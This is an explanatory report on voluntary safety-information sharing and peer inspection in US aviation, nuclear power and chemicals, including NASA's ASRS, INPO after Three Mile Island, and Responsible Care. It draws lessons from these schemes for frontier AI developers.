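# Voluntary safety collaboration in the nuclear, chemical and aviation industries as a precedent for AI developers

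## Why competing firms share safety information

In voluntary safety collaboration, firms in the same industry share information about hazards or inspect one another without being legally required to. The best-known schemes began in American aviation, nuclear power and chemicals between 1976 and 1997. They have drawn new attention because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to set up their own. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power because human safety is paramount in both and industry consortia have been key to improving it.

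If a firm tells rivals about a flaw in its own product, they may use the information to win customers, and a regulator or an injured customer's lawyer may use it as evidence. Meeting with rivals also carries a legal risk, since competition law exists to stop firms from coordinating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from cooperation with demonstrable benefits. Designers of safety schemes can address these fears in several ways. They can de-identify reports by removing whatever would reveal who sent them or which firm they concern. They can offer limited immunity, which spares people who report an event some of the penalties for it, with stated exceptions. Or they can give the data to a neutral host that neither competes with the firms nor punishes them.

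### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" for three activities that work quite differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI companies, usefully separates them in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Firms exchange safety information continuously, whether or not anything has gone wrong, to learn from one another and prevent harm. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement of this kind, under which they share information such as newly found methods of getting past a model's safeguards.

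Incident reporting starts only after an event that meets a set definition. Reports go one way, from the person or firm involved to a designated body, to keep that body informed about the industry. For example, aviation staff can voluntarily report safety incidents to a confidential database (World Economic Forum, *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*, 2022).

Incident response aims to contain and repair the damage while an emergency is still under way. Responders share information with whoever needs it to deal with the emergency. Since 1972 the American chemical industry has run Chemtrec, a centre that connects emergency crews with industry experts on the chemicals involved.

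The hard cases are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. It argues that a very broad legal duty to report would make serious cases harder to spot and make firms wary of volunteering early warnings. The Forum's members would be subject to any such duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow, but the argument is still sound. Engineers will speak less candidly at meetings if they know that a remark may trigger a legal filing. Aviation's database combines features of reporting and sharing. Reports follow an event and go one way, but staff submit them voluntarily, and the purpose is to learn from them.

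### How much a scheme asks of a member

Voluntary exchange, a standing arrangement through which firms share safety information without a legal duty, requires the least of its members. Each member largely decides what to contribute, and mainly has to provide staff time and accept the risk of a leak. Peer evaluation requires more, because the member has to admit a team that includes other firms' employees, let them examine its equipment and managers, and hear their assessment. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how this works at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, where chief executives see their plants' grades in a room full of their peers. Full self-regulation requires the most, because the industry writes rules for its members and checks or enforces them itself, so each member gives up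 some freedom in how it runs its business.

This ordering is rough, since a scheme can be strict on paper but undemanding in practice. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, required every member of the main trade association to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the firms assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). A plant manager might have found a visit from peer evaluators, as in the nuclear industry, much more demanding.

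### Shared fate

Firms put up with these demands mainly because of shared fate, meaning that one firm's accident makes all firms in the industry lose public trust or permission to operate. Walter McCarthy, the head of the utility Detroit Edison, told other nuclear executives after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," according to Taylor and Wolak.

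Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they punish both. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, give the example of the Superfund clean-up of toxic waste dumps, in which the US government could not establish which companies had filled the dumps and charged all chemical producers a fee. How much firms fear one another's mistakes also depends on whether the public can do without the industry. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear operators fear one another's accidents because other power stations can replace theirs, whereas banks have less to fear from one another's recklessness because people regard finance as essential.

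A firm has more reason to help its competitors prevent disasters when a disaster at any one of them would ruin them all. Suppose an industry has fifty firms, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing such a disaster. The chance of a year without one is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 39.5%.

| Firms that halve their own risk | Yearly chance that all fifty are ruined |
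|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| One | 39.2% |
| The other 49 | 22.6% |
| All fifty | 22.2% |

A firm has reason to police its competitors' safety because their improvements can protect it more than its own. In an industry of 50 firms, a firm that halves its own risk gains about 0.3 percentage points of safety. If it could get the other 49 to halve theirs, it would gain about 17 points, some 55 times as much.

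Given the same figures, a firm may be tempted to do nothing. If it were the only firm, halving its risk would cut its chance of ruin by half a percentage point. With 49 other firms the benefit is smaller, because in many years one of them would have ruined it anyway. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* makes this argument using the example of two divisions of one company, either of which can bankrupt the other.

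If each firm is worth $1 billion, halving its risk is worth about $3.1 million a year to a firm whose neighbours do nothing, and about $3.9 million to a firm whose neighbours have all done the same. If the work costs $3.5 million a year, no firm will start alone, but every firm would continue once all had started. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found that across a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two stable outcomes, one in which all of them invest in protection and one in which none do. If the work costs $4.5 million a year instead, a firm with no neighbours would still invest, because it would save $5 million. In a group of fifty, each firm does better by not investing, whatever the others do, even though every firm would be almost $170 million a year better off if all of them invested.

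Firms face the same problem when they police each other. If one firm pays for an inspection that makes a careless competitor halve its risk, all fifty firms benefit equally. Each would therefore prefer that another firm pay, so industries that want inspections tend to set up a common body and charge every member for it.

The example assumes that the firms' risks are independent and equal, but real risks are often neither. When many firms use the same faulty valve or software, accidents cluster, and one firm's discovery can lower the risk at all the others, so shared information is worth more than the example implies. When one firm is far worse than the rest, it deserves most of the attention. If one firm has a 10% risk and 49 have a 1% risk, halving the worst firm's risk reduces the chance of at least one accident by eleven times as much as halving another firm's.

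Accidents also rarely ruin a whole industry. Barnett and King measured a milder, more common form of shared fate by tracking the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical firms between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the average loss was about 1.1%. Once Responsible Care existed, it was negligible. So the strength of shared fate can change within a few years, and it can change with the public's mood as much as with the physical hazard. Barnett and King do not insist that losses of this size drove the firms to organise, and think fear of a much larger accident was part of the reason.

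### Free riders, adverse selection and the regulatory backstop

A free rider is a member that enjoys a scheme's reputation without doing the work. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter on trade-association codes for the National Academies, notes that firms that never join also receive many of the collective rewards, such as successful lobbying.

Adverse selection is a separate problem. If membership signals good conduct but nobody checks applicants, the firms with the worst records have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox studied roughly 1,500 chemical firms and found that those that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to take part in Responsible Care. This is at most suggestive evidence of adverse selection. Participation was a condition of belonging to a trade association far older than the programme, so many firms probably took part because they were already members,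 and King and Lenox did not find heavy polluters rushing to join in later years. Heavy polluters may also have joined because they had the most to learn.

Some of the scholars whom King and Lenox review think that embarrassment before peers, new professional norms and the spread of good practice can be enough to keep members honest. Others expect any scheme without penalties to decay. Trade associations have few penalties available, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may do to one another. Much therefore depends on a regulatory backstop, meaning a government authority that can act when self-regulation fails and whose existence makes members comply. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists either the threat of government action or pressure from campaign groups among the marks of effective programmes, along with impartial checks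 on compliance. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that firms cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose, with membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat. The nuclear case cannot show whether embarrassment is enough by itself, because it operates there alongside regulation. The industry's institute has no legal power to close a reactor, but King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

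### What a scheme can do to regulation

A voluntary scheme can prevent a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which gives the leading firms another reason to recruit the laggards. In other experiments, however, news that companies had changed their practices raised public support for a law because it drew attention to the problem.

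Self-regulation can also delay a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models regulators, firms and boycotting activists, and concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Until a law passes, an observer can't be sure whether self-regulation has delayed it or prevented it.

A voluntary scheme can also supply the content of a later law. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* concludes that governments usually step in after a first round of self-governance to develop and codify the rules. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* regards this as the main attraction of voluntary commitments, since lawmakers can see whether a practice works before they require it. Firms may have their own reasons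 to show that a practice works. Thomas Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Cato Institute, 2003) describes how the chemical company DuPont volunteered in 1988 to stop making the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its offer showed governments that a phase-out was feasible, and by 1990 they had tightened the international treaty to require one instead of a 50% cut. DuPont, which led the market in substitutes, gained more than any other firm.

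Finally, a scheme can take over part of the regulator's work. The law and the regulator remain, but officials rely on the industry's own inspectors and standards. Taylor and Wolak report that some commentators see American nuclear oversight this way, although the government keeps the power to shut a plant. One scheme can have several of these effects, and they may work against each other.

### The schemes in order of time

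Two aviation schemes appear below. The earlier one depends on people reporting problems, while the later one also uses routine flight data. This is part of a move from reactive to predictive safety, which *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (The Conversation, 2025) credits with much of the fall in risk.

| Date | Scheme |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Confidential incident reporting in American aviation |
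| December 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, nine months after Three Mile Island |
| October 1989 | Responsible Care in the United States, five years after Bhopal |
| 1997 | Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which industry, labour and government choose safety measures together |
| After 2010 | An attempt to copy the nuclear model in offshore drilling |
| March 2025 | Information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum |
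| December 2026 | A standards body for frontier AI, still at the planning stage |

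## Confidential incident reporting in aviation from 1976

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain about 25 nautical miles west of Washington Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board (Werfelman, 2024). The aircraft was working properly, but the crew had misunderstood a routine phrase from air traffic control. Another airline's pilots had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier.

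### What people knew before the crash

A controller had told the crew they were "cleared" for the approach to a Dulles runway. The captain took this to mean that they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown on his chart's side-view diagram. The controller expected them to respect the chart's other limits, including a minimum of 3,400 feet until they passed a point called Round Hill. The plane hit the mountain at about 1,675 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates crashes, found that the captain had noticed the 3,400-foot figure on the way down, discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance still let him go lower.

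The other airline, United, had started an internal programme in January 1974 that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment by the company. That October, a United crew reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet too early on the same approach. They had landed safely and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the chart.

According to the NTSB, United responded to the report by contacting the Dulles control tower, and its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport and watch flights on radar. The company also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly, so it saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. It sent a notice to all its crews, warning them that the words "cleared for approach"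 generally left them on their own. TWA's pilots never saw the notice because, as NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) explains, the industry had no accepted way to pass such a warning from one airline to the rest.

This usual account of why American aviation needed a national reporting system leaves out the earlier warnings to the FAA. TWA itself had written to the agency in July 1970 to say that pilots and controllers disagreed about what such a clearance allowed, and that the result could be disastrous. The US Air Force had been asking the FAA about the same problem since 1967. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice in December 1970, then cancelled the notice six months later. At the hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding, which the NTSB said the evidence did not support. Even United's report reached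 the FAA in some form, but the agency said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). A better channel between airlines would have helped, but the FAA also had to act on what it was told.

Witnesses at the hearing also said that pilots and controllers were not reporting unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and urged the FAA to let them report hazards with immunity.

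### Why the regulator handed its scheme to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and waived some penalties for those who reported promptly. William Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, recalls that people in aviation soon had misgivings anyway. The FAA was asking them to describe their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Reynard, a lawyer, directed the replacement system from 1980 until his death in 1996.

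The FAA chose a neutral host, NASA, the space agency, which also does aeronautics research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA had its own reason to agree, because the reports would give its researchers a steady supply of data on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity, while NASA sets its policies and handles the reports. Under the agreement, the FAA may not ask NASA who sent a report, and NASA may not disclose it to the FAA.

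### What happens to a report

An airline pilot who levels off at the wrong altitude can report the mistake online or by posting a paper form, even if nobody was hurt. Controllers, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else who sees a hazard can also file reports. They can report at any time, but must do so within ten days to be protected from a penalty.

A strip at the top of the form contains the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days. ASRS hires experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics as analysts. They check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident, because NASA must forward reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. They also look for urgent hazards.

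Analysts give every report a rough category but code only some in detail. If the pilot's account is unclear, an analyst may telephone her. The call has to happen early, because NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy. The analysts delete her name, her airline and anything else that might identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. If the analysts have coded the report in detail, the de-identified version goes into a searchable public database.

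When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office. It sends Alert Bulletins about urgent problems and For Your Information notices about lesser ones, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. It also prints extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, so that other crews can learn from them.

The secrecy seems to have held. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that contains the current terms, states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. But because the reports are de-identified, researchers who find a puzzling one years later can't ask its author what happened, and nobody can use the database to find out which airline has the most trouble. NASA also warns users of the *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports, so each one remains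 a single person's account.

### What the immunity covers

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of ASRS "immunity", though people in the industry often speak of them as one. The first, "use immunity", restricts what the FAA may do with a report. Since 1979 a federal regulation, now section 91.25 of the aviation rules, has barred the agency from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, unless they concern crimes or accidents.

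"Transactional immunity" protects the person who reported. It matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from a witness. The agency can still investigate and still make a finding of violation. Under the FAA's circular, however, it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
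- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found that the person broke aviation law or regulations.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when they knew or should have known of it.

The waiver is narrower than pilots generally believe. It covers fines and suspensions, but the circular does not mention revocation, which ends a pilot's right to fly. Because the finding of violation stands, a pilot who benefits once will probably not qualify again for five years. A separate programme covers air traffic controllers.

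The original waiver of penalties was more generous. The FAA tightened its terms in July 1979, with the consent of the system's industry advisers, after a dispute over whether people who filed reports should escape penalties at all. Reynard thinks keeping the broader terms would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thinks a scheme like ASRS could conceivably succeed without any waiver, but not without the regulator's promise not to use the reports. The later growth in reports is consistent with the idea that people did not need the more generous terms. It doesn't show that they would have reported with no waiver at all, because the FAA never ran the system without one.

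### How many people report, and what the numbers cannot show

In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its work. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000 a year, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records. The recent figures come from NASA's briefing:

| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
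| 2017 | 94,302 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

The system had received more than 2.3 million reports by its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) shows that the system received 9,881 reports that month, about half from airline and air taxi pilots and 281 from mechanics.

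None of these figures gives an accident rate, or even a rate of mistakes, because analysts don't know how many events happened, only how many people chose to report. For example, NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and says that these might be more than half of all cases or a small fraction of them. Near-collisions may also look more common in one region than another only because more pilots there have heard of ASRS.

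The waiver probably skews the data too. A pilot gains most from filing when she thinks the FAA may already know what she did, while a mechanic who notices a confusing manual but has broken no rule has less reason to file. Airlines can also forward reports from their internal programmes, so some of the growth in reports may come from better links between databases.

Both rises and falls in the number of reports have therefore been interpreted as good news. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports from charter operators to a company-level scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) listed improved safety among the likely causes, but added that people might simply be reporting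 less. Other evidence is needed to tell whether a rise or fall is good news.

The reports are much better at explaining how things go wrong. Investigators can usually establish what happened in a crash, but the pilots who could say why are often dead, and survivors may be reluctant to talk for legal reasons. People who narrowly avoided an accident can explain what went wrong, and are willing to if they have some protection. Reynard found that people admitted to human error in more than 70% of the first 297,000 reports, often in detail. Analysts sometimes found a serious problem by combining reports that each looked trivial.

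### What the alerts changed

Most documented successes are small. In 2023, after an alert about a confusing taxiway at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X marking the closed area and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA promised to correct the charts by October. Both cases come from NASA's own list of successes, and the evidence for each is a letter from the responsible body saying what it will do. Still, a wrong chart is the kind of hazard that killed the passengers of Flight 514, and this time the correction would reach every airline.

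ASRS had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. Alerts have become much rarer relative to reports, falling from one for every 11 reports in the first quarter of operation to one for every 190 in April 2026, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much gets fixed. The system has not necessarily become less useful, since early reporters may have had a backlog of long-standing hazards to report, and several people now often report the same event.

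NASA also credits ASRS with a part in larger changes, the best known being the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. AOPA, too, traces that rule to ASRS reports. NASA says ASRS was key to developing crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. These claims are plausible, but neither organisation is impartial, and others were working on the same problems.

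Outside assessments have been favourable. A study team from the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed ASRS in 1994 and produced a thorough and complimentary report. The review is some evidence that the system is well run and that people in aviation value it, but it doesn't establish how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA declared in 1996 that the system had saved lives "without any doubt", but conceded in its anniversary article thirty years later that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

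### Company programmes

Airlines later returned to programmes like United's of 1974, but with the regulator involved from the start. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report mistakes and hazards to their own company. The airline, the employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement. They review the reports together in an event review committee (Rosenkrans, 2008). More than 500 aviation organisations now have such agreements with the FAA, according to Air Facts Journal.

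The arrangement lets an airline find out that its own crews keep making the same error on the same route. It can't learn this from the ASRS database, because NASA removes the airline's name. The people on the company programme's committee can also change the training or the procedure. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* notes that these "closed" systems can gather data on a single organisation that people might not report in volume to a national system.

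Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) are also harder to trust than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An ASRS report goes to an agency that cannot punish anybody, whereas an ASAP report goes to the reporter's employer, and an FAA inspector helps to review it. Whether a pilot is protected depends on the circumstances. Rosenkrans found in 2008 that these programmes spread more slowly because it was difficult to persuade people to give up older ones that disciplined employees for honest mistakes. People also worried about public disclosure, because the FAA is a government agency and outsiders can request its records. In 2003 the FAA issued an order, the *Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information as Protected*, to keep the information it receives through ASAP from being released.

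A company programme can also repeat the failure of 1974, when United's warning did not reach other airlines. Airlines can prevent this by sending their ASAP reports to ASRS. NASA (2024) points out that this also gives the reporters the benefits of the national system. Since 2007 many airlines have gone further and pooled ASAP reports with flight-recorder data.

### What changed for the regulator

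ASRS did not replace any part of aviation law. The FAA still writes the rules and inspects airlines, and under its circular a voluntary report does not excuse anyone from filing a report that existing rules require. Some voluntary programmes hold off new rules, but ASRS did not, and if NASA and AOPA are right, it helped to produce the sterile cockpit rule.

The FAA waived fines and suspensions for accidental violations in return for prompt reports, and it treats such a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". It kept its full powers in the cases that the waiver excludes. The FAA probably gave up little, because without the waiver it would have received few of the confessions that it now cannot use, and it can still pursue any violation that it discovers itself.

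## How the US nuclear industry came to police itself after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from one of its two reactors. The operators saw the water level rising in a tank called the pressurizer. They thought this meant the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

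Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the pressurizer level rose in the same misleading way. Davis-Besse, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, escaped damage. The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had both disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know about a danger that others had already noticed, as had happened with United's warning about the approach to Dulles in 1974.

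People usually call this body the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny. According to Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, the commission wanted the industry to set itself higher safety standards and have someone check that they were met, share what each plant learned, and train operators properly, including on control-room simulators.

### Who controls the institute

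The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its founding to a shared crisis, one strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that every nuclear utility must join. No law required them to join. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that runs or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously since INPO was founded, so INPO has not had to compete with firms that stayed outside.

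INPO's founders first planned to fill its board with people from outside the industry. Taylor and Wolak recount that others argued utilities would not accept such a board's authority, and the founders gave the seats to utility executives instead. In 2007, twelve of the fourteen directors were chief executives of member companies, so INPO answers to the people whose plants it judges. It has tried to offset this with an advisory council made up mainly of outsiders. It also stays out of lobbying and publicity for nuclear power because it thinks these would damage its credibility.

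Members pay for INPO through dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. It has a budget of about $110 million a year and a staff of about 375, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which was published in May 2026 and partly written by INPO. Employees on loan from members for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of the technical staff, and INPO expected utilities to supply about 650 more for short assignments in 2025.

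### How an evaluation works

As of 2007, INPO sent a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant about every two years. INPO staff led the team, which included reactor operators and other specialists from rival utilities. The team examined operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, as well as matters that cut across departments, such as safety culture. It watched control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies and, when the timing allowed, observed a refuelling or a reactor start-up.

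The evaluators judge what they see against objectives that INPO drafts with its members. Ellis calls this an "open book quiz" because the members know the questions in advance. The objectives are deliberately stricter than the federal rules that NRC inspectors check plants against, and INPO teams assess how far each plant falls short of the best practice in the industry.

In notes from a December 1985 visit to the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, one evaluator concluded that managers spent too little time watching and coaching their staff, and pointed to a related finding from the year before. The recommendation was that managers observe work more often and make sure the problems they found were fixed. After a visit like this, the utility has to reply in writing with specific commitments, and the next team checks whether it kept them.

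INPO has since made the visits more selective. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), teams of roughly 18 to 25 people still carry out peer reviews under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the international counterpart that the industry formed after the Chernobyl accident. Two years after each peer review, INPO sends a smaller team, which can have as few as four people if the plant is doing well. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data for early signs of decline, with each monitoring leader covering about six plants.

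At the end of an evaluation, INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The rating grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO gave each of them indicators for their plants, including an overall assessment. INPO's managers base the rating on the evaluation and their own judgement, so an outsider could not recalculate it. By 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade.

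### Circulating lessons, training and help

INPO's event network is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened after Davis-Besse. If a pump fails in an unexpected way, for example, the plant enters a report in a shared database, within six working days if the matter is urgent, and completes the record within 90 days. INPO's analysts screen the report and decide whether other plants could have the same problem. If so, they issue an event report at one of four levels. Reports at the upper two levels contain recommendations that members must act on, and the rest are for information only.

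INPO's evaluators visit each plant to check what it did about the recommendations, which NASA does not do with its aviation alerts. In 2007 American plants were submitting more than 2,000 entries a year. In one example INPO gives, a plant found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have stopped the generator from working. Other plants then inspected their own generators before any of them failed. At another plant, evaluators following up an earlier recommendation found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically. INPO does not name the plants, so outsiders cannot check either story.

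INPO also evaluates the training of operators, technicians and engineers, but leaves accreditation decisions to a separate board. In 2007, five people sat on the board at a time, and no more than two could come from utilities. The board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. In 2006, it renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it reviewed and put the other 12, at two plants, on six months' probation. Both plants later won renewal.

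Finally, INPO helps members fix the problems it finds. A plant that struggles with maintenance can ask for an assistance visit, and INPO will include someone from a plant that does that kind of maintenance especially well. It made 289 such visits in 2006. This probably makes evaluations easier to accept, because INPO not only criticises a plant but also brings in people who have solved the same problem.

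### Why members comply

INPO relies first on embarrassment, since it cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how the industry transformed itself after Three Mile Island, treats communal pressure as central. In a passage that Taylor and Wolak quote, one chief executive described to Rees the annual closed session at which utility heads learn one another's ratings, and called it "management by embarrassment". Zack Pate, then INPO's president, first showed a slide naming the utilities rated 1, praised them and gave them plaques. The heads of utilities rated 2 were also pleased, and those rated 3 showed little reaction. Pate then came to the utilities rated 4 and 5, and there was a frank discussion of their problems.

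The audience matters as much as the grade. A chief executive can tell himself that a newspaper or a campaign group doesn't understand reactors, but he can't say that of the other plant operators in the room. They also have a stake in his answer, because an accident at his plant could force theirs to close.

If embarrassment fails, INPO's head raises the matter with the utility's chief executive, then with its board of directors. INPO can also summon the utility before INPO's own board. As a last step, it can suspend the utility's membership, though by 2007 it had never done so.

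The documents that INPO, the NRC and the utilities have published support something narrower than the common claim that a plant's INPO rating sets its insurance premium, although Ellis himself lists "insurance rates" among the ways INPO holds members to account.

Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor after an accident. Utilities buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that they own. They have told INPO to let NEIL see their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for anything that might affect whether it can insure them. By 1984, NEIL had made this access a condition of cover for at least one utility. In 2007, INPO also stated that suspending a utility would limit its ability to get insurance. A plant that lost its cover would breach federal rules, so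 the threat of suspension could be powerful.

None of these documents gives a formula for turning a rating into a premium, or a case in which NEIL raised a price or refused cover because of a bad evaluation. NEIL may well consider the reports when it sets its terms, but the published record shows only that it has access to them and that there was a penalty INPO had never used. This gap in the evidence matters for proposals to copy the arrangement, such as the one in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) for a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for frontier AI developers.

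Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a separate system covers harm to the public. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country pays towards the rest, whoever was at fault. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident. The NRC puts the limit at about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance, premiums and surcharge come to about $16.3 billion.

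This makes operators partly liable for one another's accidents. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The premiums give utilities a reason to want strict inspections of one another, but INPO can't use them to threaten a particular member, because the limit is the same for a reactor rated 1 as for a reactor rated 5. After Three Mile Island the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, too little for the other operators to owe anything.

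The bill is also small compared with what an operator would lose if the public turned against nuclear power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 91% of the time produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year. At the prices and running costs Taylor and Wolak gave in 2012, it would earn between $280 million and $360 million a year above its running costs. The largest possible premium, with the surcharge, is about half a year of those earnings. If the reactor closed permanently, its owner would lose them for every remaining year of the reactor's life.

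A utility that defies INPO also faces the NRC, which can shut it down. If INPO's evaluators find something that federal rules require the utility to report, they tell the utility, and if the utility doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. A plant that loses its training accreditation has to explain why to the NRC, which may send inspectors. INPO also encourages plants to let NRC staff read their evaluations on site. It has to limit what else it shares, because managers would tell its teams much less if they expected every admission to reach the government.

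### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Industry observers often cite Peach Bottom as the first proof that INPO could make a member obey. Taylor and Wolak, following Rees, write that INPO ended a stalemate with the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, by forming a panel of industry figures. The panel's harsh criticism led the company's directors to arrange the "early retirement" of its top managers. The NRC had already shut the plant down by then, which Taylor and Wolak don't mention.

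Pate gave a fuller account in a letter to a committee of the company's directors on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's chief operating officer, forwarded it to the NRC. The letter presents INPO's side, but Austin accepted in his covering letter that management was responsible for what had gone wrong.

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that the plant was getting worse. They told the chief executive, James Everett, and his deputy that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront staff who fell below standard. The plant's managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they took strong action.

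The evaluators came back early, in December 1985, and found little progress. They listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group. Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO rated it 5. Everett's team was so defensive at the meeting to discuss the results that Pate wrote again. In April 1986 he met Everett and Austin in private after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. Similar errors had already occurred at other plants, but INPO's network for spreading lessons did not help because the company had not trained its operators on them.

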